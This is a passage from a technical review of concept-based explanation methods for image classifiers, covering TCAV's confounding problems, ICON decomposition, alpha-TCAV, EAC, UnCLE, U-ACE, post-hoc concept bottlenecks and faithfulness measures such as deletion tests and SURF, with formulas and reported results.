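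The paper treats this score as misleading because the network classified all 2,374 striped triangles in the test set correctly, including those of other colours. This shows that the network did not need red, but it may still have used red as extra evidence, which would have been safe because every red shape was a triangle. The TCAV score cannot distinguish a network that uses red from one whose "red" vector contains some "triangle". Conversely, in the same set of vectors, those for concepts that exclude each other tended to have negative cosines, so a step towards "red" is partly a step away from "blue" and "green".

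*ICON decomposition*, published in August 2026, tests whether pattern vectors avoid this problem. It trains a VGG16 to classify skin lesions using photographs without a visible microscope lens. It then inserts the outline of a lens into some test pictures, more often for melanomas, so that the correlation between lens and melanoma ranges from 0.30 to 0.94. The network could not have learned the lens as a shortcut, but TCAV scores from both separating and pattern vectors remain high.

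A related test used a network that did rely on the lens. Timestamps, which the network had never seen, were added mostly to pictures with a lens. Each method's total score was divided among nine artefacts and nine classes, so an equal split would give each 5.6%. The timestamp's share was about 9% with pattern vectors and ranged from 0.5% to 11% with separating vectors.

These false alarms may have another cause besides correlation. The tests used the network's last two layers. The rest of a VGG16 is linear from there, so a single vector can only produce a TCAV score of 0 or 1. *ICON decomposition* rescales scores by their distance from 0.5, so even a meaningless vector would get the maximum score. The swings between 0.5% and 11% suggest that this doesn't fully explain the false alarms, but an earlier layer would have been a fairer test of the vectors.

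*ICON decomposition* analyzes all the concepts together. It finds the combination of concepts and the combination of activations that vary together most strongly, removes that pattern from the data, and repeats. Within each pattern, it credits the concepts in descending order of weight and gives each one only the variance that stronger concepts have not already explained, so a concept that merely accompanies a stronger one gets little. The output is the share of a layer's variance explained by each concept, the share explained by the class label, and the share that none of them explains.

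In both skin-lesion tests, the method gave the unlearned artefact a share of less than 1%. It was also tested in a simulation of 90 small networks where the true shares were known. At the last hidden layer, its shares differed from the true ones by 0.22, on a scale from 0 (perfect agreement) to 1 (complete disagreement). The best of seven alternatives scored 0.39.

For a classifier that identifies binge drinkers from brain scans, the method attributed the predictions mainly to the participants' sex. The researchers then retrained the classifier on data in which sex and drinking were unrelated, and its accuracy fell from 60% to 53%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. This drop is good support for the attribution, and it comes from an experiment that doesn't use concept vectors.

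The drawback is that the method's rule favours the strongest concept, so if a network uses both of two correlated concepts, the weaker one can look irrelevant. The method also measures what a layer contains, so a concept may account for a large share of the variance in a middle layer and have no effect on the output. *ICON decomposition* recommends following each concept through the layers to see whether it reaches the logit.

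### Position and depth

A convolutional layer keeps a separate set of activations for each position in the image, so a concept vector has separate entries for each position. If all the example pictures have stripes on the left, the vector can come to mean "stripes on the left". *Explaining Explainability* checks for this by measuring the length of the vector's entries at each position. In its experiments with a concept confined to one side of the example pictures, the entries for the other side were close to zero, so gradients there could hardly affect the TCAV score.

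They also trained a network on classes that depend on position. For the class "striped triangles on the left", vectors for stripes and triangles on the left had high scores, while scores for the right-hand versions often did not differ significantly from those of random vectors. This dependence on position is useful because it shows that the network treats the two sides differently, and it misleads only an analyst who believes the vector stands for stripes anywhere. Layers that average over all positions do not have this problem.

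The choice of layer can also change the conclusion. Ideally, a concept's vectors at two layers would be equivalent, meaning that adding the first vector and running the network up to the second layer would give the same activations as adding the second vector there. *Explaining Explainability* proves that this requires the layers in between to be linear, apart from a repeating part whose period exactly matches the first vector, which is very unlikely in a real network. For "striped" in a late layer of a ResNet50, the researchers searched directly for an equivalent vector and could not find one.

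The direction of a concept's effect under TCAV can depend on the layer. One measure of agreement between layers is $|2q-1|$, where $q$ is the share of layers in which a concept scored higher than random vectors did. It is 1 if all layers agree on the direction of the effect and 0 if they split evenly. It averaged 0.841 on Elements and 0.868 for 16 concepts and six ImageNet classes on a ResNet50, which means that on average about 92% and 93% of layers agreed with the majority. But in 23% of the cases on Elements and 14% on ImageNet, at least a quarter of the layers disagreed with the majority.

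For example, the concept "cross" had a positive effect on the class "solid red squares" at one layer and a negative effect at the next, although classifiers detected the cross with more than 93% accuracy at both. Both scores may be correct, because a step along a vector is a different intervention at each layer, and later layers may represent a different aspect of the concept. *Explaining Explainability* recommends testing several layers, which Shukla and colleagues did not do for CAVLI.

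### Random examples and smoother scores

Even with the concept pictures and the layer fixed, the vector depends on which random pictures the analyst draws. Wenkmann and Garreau (September 2025) proved that for $N$ random pictures and a fixed set of concept pictures, the fitted vector $v_N$ settles down in the usual statistical way:

$$\sqrt{N}\,(v_N - v_\infty) \to \mathcal{N}(0, \Sigma_v),$$

where $\Sigma_v$ is a fixed covariance matrix. The variance of the vector, summed over its entries, therefore falls as $1/N$, so ten times as many random pictures give a tenth of the variance. The proof needs some technical conditions, such as random pictures whose activations surround the mean of the concept pictures on all sides. In experiments with 10 to 300 random examples, the rule held approximately for images, tables, text and models that combine images with text.

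The variance of TCAV scores, by contrast, often fell at first and then levelled off, because of the sign flips near zero described earlier. Wenkmann and Garreau recommend dividing the random pictures among many vectors and averaging the resulting TCAV scores. The variance of the average falls in inverse proportion to the number of vectors. When the vector itself must be stable, they recommend computing a single difference of means from as many random pictures as possible.

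Schnoor and colleagues (May 2026) argue against dividing the pictures. If an image's sensitivity is twice its standard error (the amount it typically varies from one draw of pictures to the next), a single vector computed from all the pictures gets the sign right 98% of the time. Five vectors computed from a fifth of the pictures each are noisier, and their average score is only 0.81. Averaging over smaller sets makes the score vary less but pulls it towards 0.5.

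Their alternative, α-TCAV, uses one vector and replaces the yes-or-no vote of each image with a graded one:

$$\mathrm{TCAV}^{(\kappa)}_{C,k} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \Phi\!\left(\kappa\,\frac{S_{C,k}(x_i)}{\tau_i}\right).$$

Here $m$ is the number of images in the class, $\tau_i$ is the standard error of image $i$'s sensitivity, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The constant $\kappa$ sets how sharply the vote changes when the sensitivity is near zero. With $\kappa = 1$, a sensitivity of 0.02 and a standard error of 0.04 give a vote of $\Phi(0.5)$, or 0.69, where TCAV would count 1. If a new draw of random pictures changed the sensitivity to −0.02, the vote would fall to 0.31, where TCAV would count 0.

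With $\kappa = 1$, each vote is the probability that the true sensitivity is positive, assuming normal errors and a flat prior. A smaller value, $\kappa = 1/\sqrt{s-1}$, gives the same expected score as averaging over $s$ vectors. Schnoor and colleagues prove that, under their model, the variance of this score is never larger than that of the averaged score, and for an image with a true sensitivity of zero it is about a third smaller.

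Smoothing reduces the randomness in a neutral concept's votes but does not remove it. If the true sensitivity is zero and $\kappa = 1$, the vote for an image is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, however many random pictures the analyst uses. Its variance is 1/12, compared with 1/4 for a yes-or-no vote. The votes also measure certainty, not the size of the sensitivity. As $N$ grows, the standard errors shrink, so a sensitivity of 0.002 eventually gets the same vote as a sensitivity of 2.

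More importantly, α-TCAV assumes the vector's direction is correct. In the two-activation example, a separating vector fitted to many pictures has a sensitivity of −0.71 with a tiny standard error, so the score is almost exactly 0 and the analyst confidently draws the wrong conclusion. Schnoor and colleagues use pattern vectors in their experiments, which removes this error but not the confounding in the example pictures.

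An experiment with photographs of 200 bird species demonstrates the remaining problem. Birds with a given attribute tend to belong to certain species, so a vector learned from all the photographs partly represents species. The experiment compared the scores from this vector with those from a reference vector that averages differences within each species. As the number of examples grew, the error of some smoothed scores rose slightly, because they were still based on the wrong vector and there was less noise to mask the difference between its direction and the reference vector's.

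### Concepts that have no single direction

Some concepts have no correct vector. *Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) gives the example of stripes in a network that recognises tigers, zebras, lions and cows. Suppose a layer places tigers near (1, 1), zebras near (−1, −1), lions near (1, −1) and cows near (−1, 1). A straight line can separate any one animal from the other three, so the network can classify all four. But no straight line separates the two striped animals from the two plain ones. The difference of means fails too, because both groups average to (0, 0), which makes the pattern vector zero.

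Crabbé and van der Schaar represent such a concept as a region. They fit a classifier that uses an activation's closeness to the examples to draw a curved boundary, and they define the region as everything on the concept's side of that boundary. They replace the TCAV score with the share of a class's images that fall in the region. In the example, tigers and zebras would score close to 1 for stripes, and lions and cows close to 0.

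This handles scattered concepts, but the score doesn't measure whether the classifier's output depends on the concept. It uses no gradient and none of the layers after the chosen one, so zebras would score close to 1 for stripes even if the rest of the network ignored stripes.

### One vector, used twice

CAVLI uses its concept vector in both the concept map and the original photograph's sensitivity, which is the last factor of the CDS. An error in the vector therefore affects both, and the two effects can mask each other.

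If the output of the model that ignores the concept rises with the second activation at an increasing rate, the slope differs between copies. With the true direction (1, 0), every sensitivity is zero and the concept map is blank. With the separating vector, each sensitivity is −0.71 times the slope. Copies with a high output also have a steep slope, so the concept map is roughly a negative of the decision map. If the correlation between the maps is −0.9 and the slope at the original photograph is 0.8, the last factor is −0.57 and the CDS is (−0.9) × (−0.57), or +0.51. CAVLI therefore reports strong positive dependence on a concept that the model does not use, whereas plain TCAV would at least have reported a negative effect.

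A small error in the concept vector is enough to make the concept map misleading. If the vector were (1, 0.05), very close to the correct one, the sensitivities would be only 0.05 times the slope, but the correlation would still be 0.9 because it doesn't depend on their size. The last factor would reduce the CDS to about 0.04. But an analyst looking at the heatmaps might still see a clear concept map that matches the decision map, particularly if the software rescales each map to its own brightest patch.

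Averaging the CDS over several vectors does not remove the error either. If chance tilts the vector towards (1, 0.05) in one run and (1, −0.05) in the next, the sensitivities cancel on average, but the CDS values do not, because reversing every sensitivity leaves the CDS unchanged, as shown earlier. The analyst should average the vectors first and then calculate the CDS once.

The method would be sounder with two vectors. An earlier section suggested fitting the concept map to the activations' component along the concept vector, which measures how much of the concept each copy contains. A separating vector suits this measurement because it cancels distractors. The last factor measures the effect of adding the concept, so it requires a pattern vector.

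## Surrogates that use concepts as their inputs

CAVLI fits two surrogates to superpixels and infers from their agreement that a decision depends on a concept. A more direct design fits one surrogate whose inputs are the concepts themselves:

$$p_k(x) \approx \beta_0 + \sum_j \beta_j\, c_j(x).$$

Here $c_j(x)$ indicates whether, or how strongly, image $x$ contains concept $j$, and $\beta_j$ is the concept's weight. If grassland is one of the inputs, the analyst can read its weight for the buffalo photograph without comparing a second heatmap. The difficulty is obtaining the values $c_j$, which the analyst can do either by switching concepts on and off in the photograph or by measuring how strongly they are present.

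### Switching objects on and off

Sun, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Explain Any Concept*, take the first route with a method called EAC. It explains one photograph in three steps:

1. Segment Anything (SAM), the segmentation model that *Beyond Pixels* also uses, divides the photograph into objects. Each object counts as a concept.
2. EAC masks random subsets of the objects, records the network's class probabilities, and trains a small surrogate to predict them from the masks.
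3. EAC uses the surrogate to estimate each object's Shapley value, then shows the user the photograph with only the highest-scoring objects visible.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's payoff among its players. Here the players are the $n$ objects, and the payoff $u(S)$ is the class probability when only the objects in the set $S$ are visible. The value of object $i$ is

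$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{S \not\ni i} \binom{n-1}{|S|}^{-1}\big[u(S\cup\{i\})-u(S)\big],$$

which averages what the object adds to sets of each size, then averages over the sizes. In the three-patch zebra photograph from the first section, the flank adds 0.58 when nothing else is visible, 0.65 when either the head or the grass is, and 0.60 when both are. Its Shapley value is the average of these, 0.61. The head's is 0.21 and the grass's is 0.06. The three add up to 0.88, exactly the difference between the full photograph's probability (0.90) and the fully masked one's (0.02). LIME's coefficients of 0.62, 0.22 and 0.07 are similar but carry no such guarantee.

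Exact Shapley values require $2^n$ masked copies, which is 1,024 for ten objects but over a million for twenty. EAC therefore samples subsets, and it runs them through the surrogate instead of the network. The surrogate is

$$p'(z) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W g(z) + b\big),$$

where $z$ is the mask over the objects, $g$ is a small trained model, and $W$ and $b$ are the network's own final layer, kept fixed. Sun and colleagues intend $g$ to mimic the network's feature extractor. But they train it only to match the class probabilities, and different features can produce the same probabilities, so $g$ may reach them in its own way.

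Sharing the final layer greatly improves the surrogate's explanations. Sun and colleagues tested explanations of a ResNet-50 by revealing objects in order of importance and measuring the area under the probability curve, where higher is better. On ImageNet, EAC's surrogate scored 81.8, a linear surrogate 78.1, and EAC's surrogate without the shared layer 50.4. On COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, the scores were 87.1, 74.9 and 42.9. The linear surrogate took 36 seconds on ImageNet, while EAC's took 245. Using the network itself took more than 24 hours for one image, but this must reflect an enormous number of samples, because evaluating every subset of ten objects would take only about as many runs as LIME makes by default.

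In the main comparison, EAC scored 83.4 on ImageNet and LIME with superpixels scored 76.6. The comparison does not isolate the benefit of using objects, because EAC also uses a different surrogate and importance score. Sun and colleagues also asked six graduate students to choose the most understandable of eight explanations. At least two of the three students assigned to each image agreed on 184 of 200 images, and they favoured EAC on 137 of those. This shows that people like to see whole objects, but the students did not judge whether the explanations were correct.

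An object is also a weaker kind of concept than the ones TCAV handles. SAM outlines objects without naming them, so EAC, like LIME, shows which parts of an image influenced the network's output but not what the network detected there. EAC also depends on SAM's segmentation, which seemed to work less well on some kinds of image in preliminary tests by Sun and colleagues.

### Editing objects out

EAC masks objects, which produces off-manifold images. *Beyond Attribution* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) instead uses a generative model to remove objects. Its framework, UnCLE, called ConLUX in a 2024 version, changes the inputs of existing explanation methods but not their algorithms. For images, SAM again finds the objects. UnCLE then draws random combinations of objects to keep, and a diffusion model paints over the others. The explanation method fits its usual surrogate to the classifier's outputs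 on these edited images.

Liu and colleagues apply UnCLE to four methods. LIME gives each object a coefficient, and Kernel SHAP estimates Shapley values with a weighted regression. Anchors looks for a sufficient condition, such as "if the truck bed and the wheels are present, the prediction stays 'pickup'". LORE fits a decision tree and uses it to find which changes would lead to a different class.

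An object detector confirmed that 98.1% of the edited test pictures met the requirements. This check would not detect a leftover shadow or an accidental change elsewhere in the picture. Instructing the generator to blend the selected area into the background is a more serious problem for anyone looking for shortcuts. If the suspected shortcut is the background itself, such as the grass around a buffalo, the generator may fill the area with more grass.

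Liu and colleagues report an average improvement in fidelity of 56.8%, but this figure combines text, image and multimodal tasks and several measures. For LIME and Kernel SHAP, they hid the most important inputs and measured the average drop in the probability of the original class. For LIME on images, this drop rose from 44.0 to 62.2 points in one comparison on YOLOv8, from 47.3 to 64.5 on a vision transformer, and from 29.7 to 48.1 on ResNet-50. The average gain over all tasks, including text, was smaller, at 16.4 points, so LIME's improvement does not come mainly from text.

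For Anchors, the relative gains were much larger on text than on images. Its rules originally applied to 3% to 5% of altered texts, and using concepts raised this to 23% to 25%. On images, the original rules already applied to a larger share, so the same increase in percentage points would be a smaller relative gain.

The deletion test probably favors the object-based methods because it hides a given percentage of the inputs, whatever their size. Hiding the top 10% of ten objects can remove an entire zebra, while hiding the top 10% of a hundred superpixels removes ten patches and may leave much of the animal visible. A larger drop in probability may therefore reflect the larger area hidden rather than a better ranking.

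A comparison with other concept-based methods avoids this difference in units. Each method had to predict whether the classifier would keep its original answer when the input was altered. The table shows the average accuracy over nine pairs of image network and dataset, and over four pairs of language model and dataset.

| Inputs | Best earlier concept method | Kernel SHAP with UnCLE | All UnCLE explanations combined |
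|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 80.0% (EAC) | 86.8% | 91.0% |
| Text | 79.4% (TBM) | 85.3% | 90.6% |

The gains over earlier concept methods are about the same for images and text. EAC was at a disadvantage if the altered images came from the diffusion editor, because its surrogate learns from masked images.

UnCLE's rules also helped people predict a classifier's labels. In a study of 18 graduate students, when participants expected an edit to change the label, they were right 97.0% of the time with LORE's rules and 82.8% with EAC's explanations. The task suited the rules because they state which changes should alter the label.

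The improved version is slower, with UnCLE taking 12.31 seconds per image and LIME 2.35. SCLIME addresses another weakness of LIME, its instability. *A Faithful and Stable Explanation Method for Image Classification* argues that earlier variants improved either the sampling or the concepts, and that SCLIME combines fidelity, stability and comprehensibility.

### Regressing logits on concept scores

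Concepts such as "striped" or "dim lighting" have no outline, so an analyst cannot cut them out of a picture but can measure them across many pictures. The basic procedure is to project each picture's activations onto a set of concept vectors, giving one number per concept, and then regress the network's logit for a class on these numbers. The regression weights describe how the logit varies with each concept across the collection of pictures, called the probe dataset. Unlike EAC and UnCLE, which explain one photograph, this procedure explains a class.

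Piratla, Heo and colleagues (2023), in *Estimation of Concept Explanations Should be Uncertainty-Aware*, show that ordinary least squares can give badly distorted weights. Suppose the zebra logit equals the amount of stripes, $s$, and the analyst has supplied only two irrelevant concepts, "sofa" and "lamp". Both concept vectors mostly measure some unrelated quantity $r$, but each overlaps slightly with stripes by accident:

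$$c_{\text{sofa}} = 0.02\,s + 0.98\,r, \qquad c_{\text{lamp}} = 0.01\,s + 0.99\,r.$$

Only a weight of 99 for the sofa and −98 for the lamp cancels $r$ and recovers $s$. The regression then fits perfectly, but the explanation is nonsense. If $s$ and $r$ are uncorrelated and have unit variance, adding a penalty equal to the sum of the squared weights reduces the weights to about 0.01 and 0.00.

Irrelevant concepts on the list can outscore the relevant one because of noise. If each has an independent 5% chance of doing so, the relevant concept ranks first 60% of the time with ten irrelevant concepts, but only 8% of the time with fifty. If a concept never appears in the probe dataset, its measured values are only noise and the data can't determine its weight.

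Piratla and colleagues' method, U-ACE, estimates how noisy each concept is and penalises the noisy ones more. It uses CLIP, a model that places images and phrases in the same vector space, so the analyst can specify a concept in words. For image $x$ and concept $j$, let $\theta_j$ be the angle between CLIP's vectors for the image and for the phrase. U-ACE then searches the last layer of the network under study for the direction that best reproduces CLIP's scores over the probe dataset, and $\cos\alpha_j$ measures how well it succeeds. The concept's score and margin of error are

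$$m_j(x) = \cos\theta_j\cos\alpha_j, \qquad s_j(x) = \sin\theta_j\sin\alpha_j.$$

If $\cos\theta_j$ is 0.25 and the network reproduces the concept well, with $\cos\alpha_j = 0.9$, the score is 0.23 with a margin of 0.42. If the network reproduces it poorly, with $\cos\alpha_j = 0.3$, the score falls to 0.08 and the margin rises to 0.92. U-ACE averages each concept's margin over the probe dataset to obtain $\epsilon_j$. Its best estimate of the weights for class $k$ minimises

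$$\sum_i \Big(h_k(f(x_i)) - \sum_j w_j m_j(x_i)\Big)^2 + \rho \sum_j \epsilon_j^2 w_j^2,$$

where $\rho$ balances fit against noise and is tuned on the same data. This is ridge regression with a separate penalty for each concept. U-ACE also reports the uncertainty of each weight, and Piratla and colleagues rank concepts by the weight divided by its standard deviation.

All the variation in a concept's scores between pictures comes from CLIP, because $\cos\alpha_j$ is the same for every picture. The network's activations only determine how far U-ACE shrinks those scores and how heavily it penalises the concept's weight. A large weight for stripes therefore shows that the logit rises with what CLIP recognises as stripes, which may differ from what the network recognises. Piratla and colleagues acknowledge that their margins do not account for gaps in what CLIP has learned.

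The penalty also can't make up for a missing important concept if the list includes a clear substitute. Suppose the zebra logit is twice the amount of stripes, and the list includes "savanna" but not "stripes". If stripes and savanna have unit variance and a correlation of 0.6, least squares gives savanna a weight of 1.2, even if savanna has no effect on the logit. U-ACE would keep most of this weight if the network encodes savanna clearly, because the estimated noise would be low.

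### How well U-ACE finds relevant concepts

A controlled test supported the theory about surplus concepts. Piratla and colleagues trained small networks on images of cars and planes with a letter pasted in one corner, then expanded a list of twelve relevant concepts with up to 50 animal concepts. As the number of animal concepts grew, U-ACE kept ranking the relevant concepts high, while two regressions without its noise penalty ranked them lower and lower.

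No ground truth exists for a scene classifier with 730 candidate concepts, so Piratla and colleagues used a regression on human concept labels as the reference. They converted each method's importance scores to ranks between 0 and 1 and measured the average difference from the reference for that method's top 20 concepts. U-ACE was closest with both probe datasets. Its average difference was 0.09 with ADE20K and 0.11 with Pascal, compared with 0.13 and 0.41 for TCAV.

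Switching probe datasets also changed U-ACE's ranks the least, by 0.19 on average, compared with 0.41 for TCAV. But the reference changed by 0.41 too. If the reference is accurate, a good method's ranks should change with it, and if it is not, being close to it is little evidence that a method is good. Stability alone is easy to achieve, since a method that always returned the same ranking would show a change of 0.

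The most practical test used an ImageNet classifier and 40 classes with a known incidental feature, such as doors in pictures of doormats. Given a list of 2,020 words, U-ACE ranked the known feature in its top 50 for 36 classes, and the two unpenalised regressions did so for 29 and 31. Random ranking would do so for about one class. U-ACE is useful for shortlisting possible shortcuts. However, a person would have to check up to 50 words per class, and the experiment did not measure how many of those words were false alarms.

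### Post-hoc concept bottlenecks

The two regressions that Piratla and colleagues compared with U-ACE come from post-hoc concept bottlenecks. These models keep a trained encoder $f$ and replace the head. A projection $\pi$ turns the activations into concept scores, and a simple classifier $h$, often a sparse linear one, predicts the class from those scores. The complete model is $h(\pi(f(x)))$.

A bottleneck is usually built to replace the original network. Its weights describe its own decisions exactly, but the original head may have combined the activations differently. To use a bottleneck as a surrogate, an analyst should train it on the original network's outputs instead of the correct labels, so that it reproduces the network's mistakes too. U-ACE does this by fitting its surrogate to the network's logits.

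A close match still doesn't show that the concept scores mean what their labels suggest. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, found that bottlenecks with random projections can achieve competitive accuracy. The reason is that enough random projections preserve the information in the activations, and the classifier can reconstruct what it needs. Take a layer with two activations and a logit equal to the first, and define two meaningless "concepts" as the sum and the difference of the activations:

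$$c_1 = a_1 + a_2, \qquad c_2 = a_1 - a_2, \qquad a_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}c_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}c_2 .$$

The surrogate fits perfectly with weights of one half. If the analyst had labelled the two directions "stripes" and "grass", the result would look like an explanation. Real layers have thousands of activations, but Schmalwasser and colleagues prove that $m$ random directions are enough for an exact reconstruction when the head is linear and the activations vary within a subspace of $m$ dimensions.

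The projection therefore needs its own check. Schmalwasser and colleagues identify one way it can go wrong: if the concept labels come from a separate collection of pictures, the concept may look different there than in the task's own pictures. The error on the task's pictures is at most the error on the labelled collection, plus half a measure of how far the two collections differ, plus terms for sample size and for how well any single projection could serve both. An analyst can test for a difference by training a classifier to tell the two collections apart. If the classifier succeeds easily, the concept scores are less reliable.

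If a model such as CLIP supplies the labels, its consistent mistakes don't cancel out as random ones tend to. If a labeller always reports "sky" and "clouds" together, the projection for clouds will learn to respond to clear sky. U-ACE has this problem because it takes its scores from CLIP. Its noise penalty doesn't help, since a consistent mistake can be easy for the network to reproduce.

### Predicting the concepts instead

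ConceptSMILE, suggested in an earlier section as a model for CAVLI's concept map, fits a surrogate with concepts as its outputs rather than its inputs. Mollapour and colleagues use it to audit whether a model's concept responses are reliable.

The experiment used 40 photographs of the retina, each divided into about seven superpixels, with 50 masked copies of each photograph. The surrogate was XGBoost, an ensemble of decision trees, which can represent interactions between superpixels that a linear formula misses. For the segmentation model MedSAM, XGBoost achieved the average $R^2$ (share of variation explained) of 0.85 mentioned earlier, compared with 0.65 for a linear surrogate using the same weighting. For a vision-language model asked about the same concepts, the figures were 0.51 and 0.36. The gap suggests that LIME's linear formula would fit concept responses poorly, at least with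 superpixels this large.

The study did not include a diagnostic classifier, so the figure of 0.85 does not measure how one reaches a diagnosis. MedSAM's response to "lesion" can be perfectly predictable from the masks even if a diagnostic network ignores lesions. Mollapour and colleagues note that high fidelity does not prove causation.

A high $R^2$ does not even show that the response comes from the right part of the image. On one of the four datasets, the surrogate for MedSAM's lesion response had an $R^2$ of 0.89, but a randomly chosen lesion region received a higher attribution than a randomly chosen region without a lesion only 18% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

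### What changes compared with CAVLI

The methods differ in the access they need and the concepts they allow:

| Method | Surrogate's inputs | What it explains | Access needed | Possible concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAVLI | Superpixels | One prediction | Outputs, activations and gradients | Any with example pictures |
| EAC | Objects | One prediction | Outputs and final-layer weights | Objects SAM can outline |
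| UnCLE | Objects | One prediction | Outputs only | Objects, and attributes an editor can change |
| U-ACE | CLIP-based scores | A class | Logits and last-layer activations | Any phrase CLIP understands |
| ConceptSMILE | Superpixels | A concept's response in one image | Outputs of the concept model | Those the concept model reports |

None of the four alternatives requires gradients, so saturation and the constant slope at the penultimate layer do not affect them. The signs of their weights are also easier to interpret. A negative weight for grass means the surrogate's class output falls when grass is added, whereas CAVLI gives a concept and its opposite the same score. Like all surrogate weights, these describe the network only as far as the surrogate agrees with it.

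However, the object-based methods can use only a narrower range of concepts. Shukla introduces TCAV with the examples "gender" and "stripes", and neither is an object that SAM could outline and a generator could remove. Deleting a person removes gender along with everything else about them. Liu and colleagues show UnCLE changing attributes such as colour and texture, using a dataset in which people had already labelled those attributes, but they report no fidelity measurements for this example.

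U-ACE lets users specify concepts as phrases, such as "gender", "striped" or "dim lighting", but it can't show whether lighting mattered for one particular face. An analyst could try fitting its regression to altered copies of that face instead of a probe dataset. Making the copies by masking patches would not work well, because concepts that share a patch would change together and the regression could not separate their weights. The copies would have to vary one concept at a time, which requires an image editor that can change the lighting without changing the smile.

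## When is a concept explanation faithful to the model?

A surrogate fitted to concepts describes a network only as far as the two produce the same outputs, and Kumar and Ahuja build their definition of faithfulness on this. Let $E(x)$ stand for everything an explanation gives the user about an image $x$, such as a list of concepts with their amounts and importance scores. The surrogate $s$ is a stated rule for calculating the class outputs from $E(x)$ alone. With $\phi(x)$ for the network's own outputs and $d$ for a measure of distance, the explanation's error is

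$$\int d\big(\phi(x),\,s(E(x))\big)\,dx,$$

which in practice means the average distance over a set of test images. A completely faithful explanation has an error of zero for every image. An explanation that comes without a rule has no score at all under this definition.

The score also depends on the choice of test inputs. In *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, Burger (2026) trained a small network to separate two crescents of points and fitted local surrogates at 50 points near the boundary. The average squared gap between the surrogate's probability and the network's was 0.0536 over the whole neighbourhood of a point, but 0.1094 in its immediate surroundings, which a local explanation should describe best.

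Faithfulness measures how well an explanation matches the model, rather than the world. If a classifier recognises wolves by the snow around them, a faithful explanation gives snow a large weight. However, a surrogate that closely matches a network's outputs does not necessarily show why the network predicts well. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) found surrogates that did match closely but predicted the data worse than a linear model trained on the data directly.

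### Deletion tests

Many studies of concept explanations have instead used deletion and insertion tests. In a deletion test, the researcher removes concepts one at a time, most important first, and records how quickly the class output falls. An insertion test starts from an empty input and adds concepts back. The scores for EAC and UnCLE in the previous section came from these tests, which remain common. For example, *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) compares methods by the area under the insertion curve minus the area under the deletion curve.

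Published faithfulness scores are hard to compare because researchers delete concepts in different ways. ACE, an early method that clusters image segments into concepts, paints the pixels grey. *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (2023) describes each concept by several directions instead of one, and its test fills the pixels by inpainting. The test plots accuracy against the share of pixels covered, because segments differ in size between methods. *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues, 2025) introduces a successor, HU-MCD, whose test simulates running the network on an irregularly shaped picture. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) leaves the picture unchanged and sets the concept's amount in the activations to zero.

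Kumar and Ahuja object that nobody knows how to delete a concept completely without affecting others. Even in a linear model, the way a concept is altered can decide which concept looks most important. Suppose the zebra logit is twice the amount of stripes plus the amount of grass, and a photograph has 1 unit of stripes and 3 of grass. Setting each concept to zero in turn lowers the logit by 2 for stripes and 3 for grass, so grass ranks first. Adding random noise between 0 and 1 instead raises the logit by an average of 1 for stripes and 0.5 for grass, so stripes rank first.

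*Back to the Baseline* proves a similar result for pixels. In a linear model, gradient × input achieves the best deletion score if deleted pixels are set to zero, and the plain gradient does if noise is added to them instead. In tests of more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet50, the ranking changed substantially with the fill used for deleted pixels. Insertion gave steadier rankings, but 80% of the insertion score came from images far from the training data. No existing fill in the tests both removed the information and kept the image realistic.

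The second objection is that deletion can produce off-manifold inputs, on which a network may behave unpredictably. Kumar and Ahuja cite work in which researchers altered a model's behaviour on such inputs to hide that it relied on a feature for ordinary ones. This objection has less force when the researcher deletes concepts at the last layer, as CRAFT's test allows. The network then only has to compute a weighted sum, so an unusual activation cannot make it behave erratically, though it is still unclear what setting a concept to zero means.

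Some researchers have tried to fix deletion tests. According to *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026), ROAR retrains the model on the altered inputs to separate the effect of losing information from the effect of unfamiliar images. But the result then describes the retrained network rather than the one the user asked about. Another test, ROAD, avoids retraining by filling the gaps with estimated values, after its developers found that the shape of the deleted area can itself reveal the class.

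Even a flawless deletion test would check only the order of the importance scores. The theorem by Fel and colleagues about the penultimate layer implies that any scores in the right order achieve the best possible result. If grass contributes 3 to a logit and stripes contribute 2, scores of 300 and 2 would badly mislead a reader but do as well on the test as scores of 3 and 2.

### Surrogates that do too much

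Two earlier methods, ICE and ConceptSHAP, came with tests that use a surrogate. ICE splits a layer's activations into additive parts by non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which allows no negative amounts. Its test rebuilds the activations from the concept amounts, then runs the network's own head on them. ConceptSHAP learns concept vectors that preserve the network's accuracy. Its test trains a two-layer perceptron, a small neural network with about a million parameters, to rebuild the activations, then runs the head on them.

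Both tests can flatter an explanation, because the surrogate does work that no user could do. Someone who reads "stripes 0.6, mane 0.3" can't run a million-parameter network in their head. Both tests also ignore the importance scores, which are often what the user looks at first. Kumar and Ahuja therefore set three requirements:

1. The surrogate should be as simple as possible, because it stands for the reasoning that a person would need to get from the explanation to the prediction.
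2. It should use every part of the explanation. A part left out could be wrong without affecting the score.
3. The measure of error should cover all the classes, not only the predicted or correct one.

### SURF's surrogate and its two errors

Kumar and Ahuja's own measure is SURF (Surrogate Faithfulness), which they presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in June 2026. It starts from the observation that a network's last layer already has the form of a concept explanation. For activations $a$, the logit of class $k$ is

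$$w_k\cdot a + b_k = \lVert w_k\rVert\left(\frac{w_k}{\lVert w_k\rVert}\cdot a\right)+b_k .$$

The bracket is the amount of a single concept, whose vector points along the class's weights, and $\lVert w_k\rVert$ is its importance. SURF applies the same form to any explanation. If $u_{kj}(x)$ is the amount of class $k$'s concept $j$ in the image and $I_{kj}$ is its importance, the surrogate's logit is

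$$\hat y_k(x) = \sum_j I_{kj}\,u_{kj}(x),$$

plus the network's own constant $b_k$. Nothing in this formula needs training.

SURF reports two errors. For $n$ images and $K$ classes, with $y_k$ and $p_k$ for the network's logits and probabilities, they are

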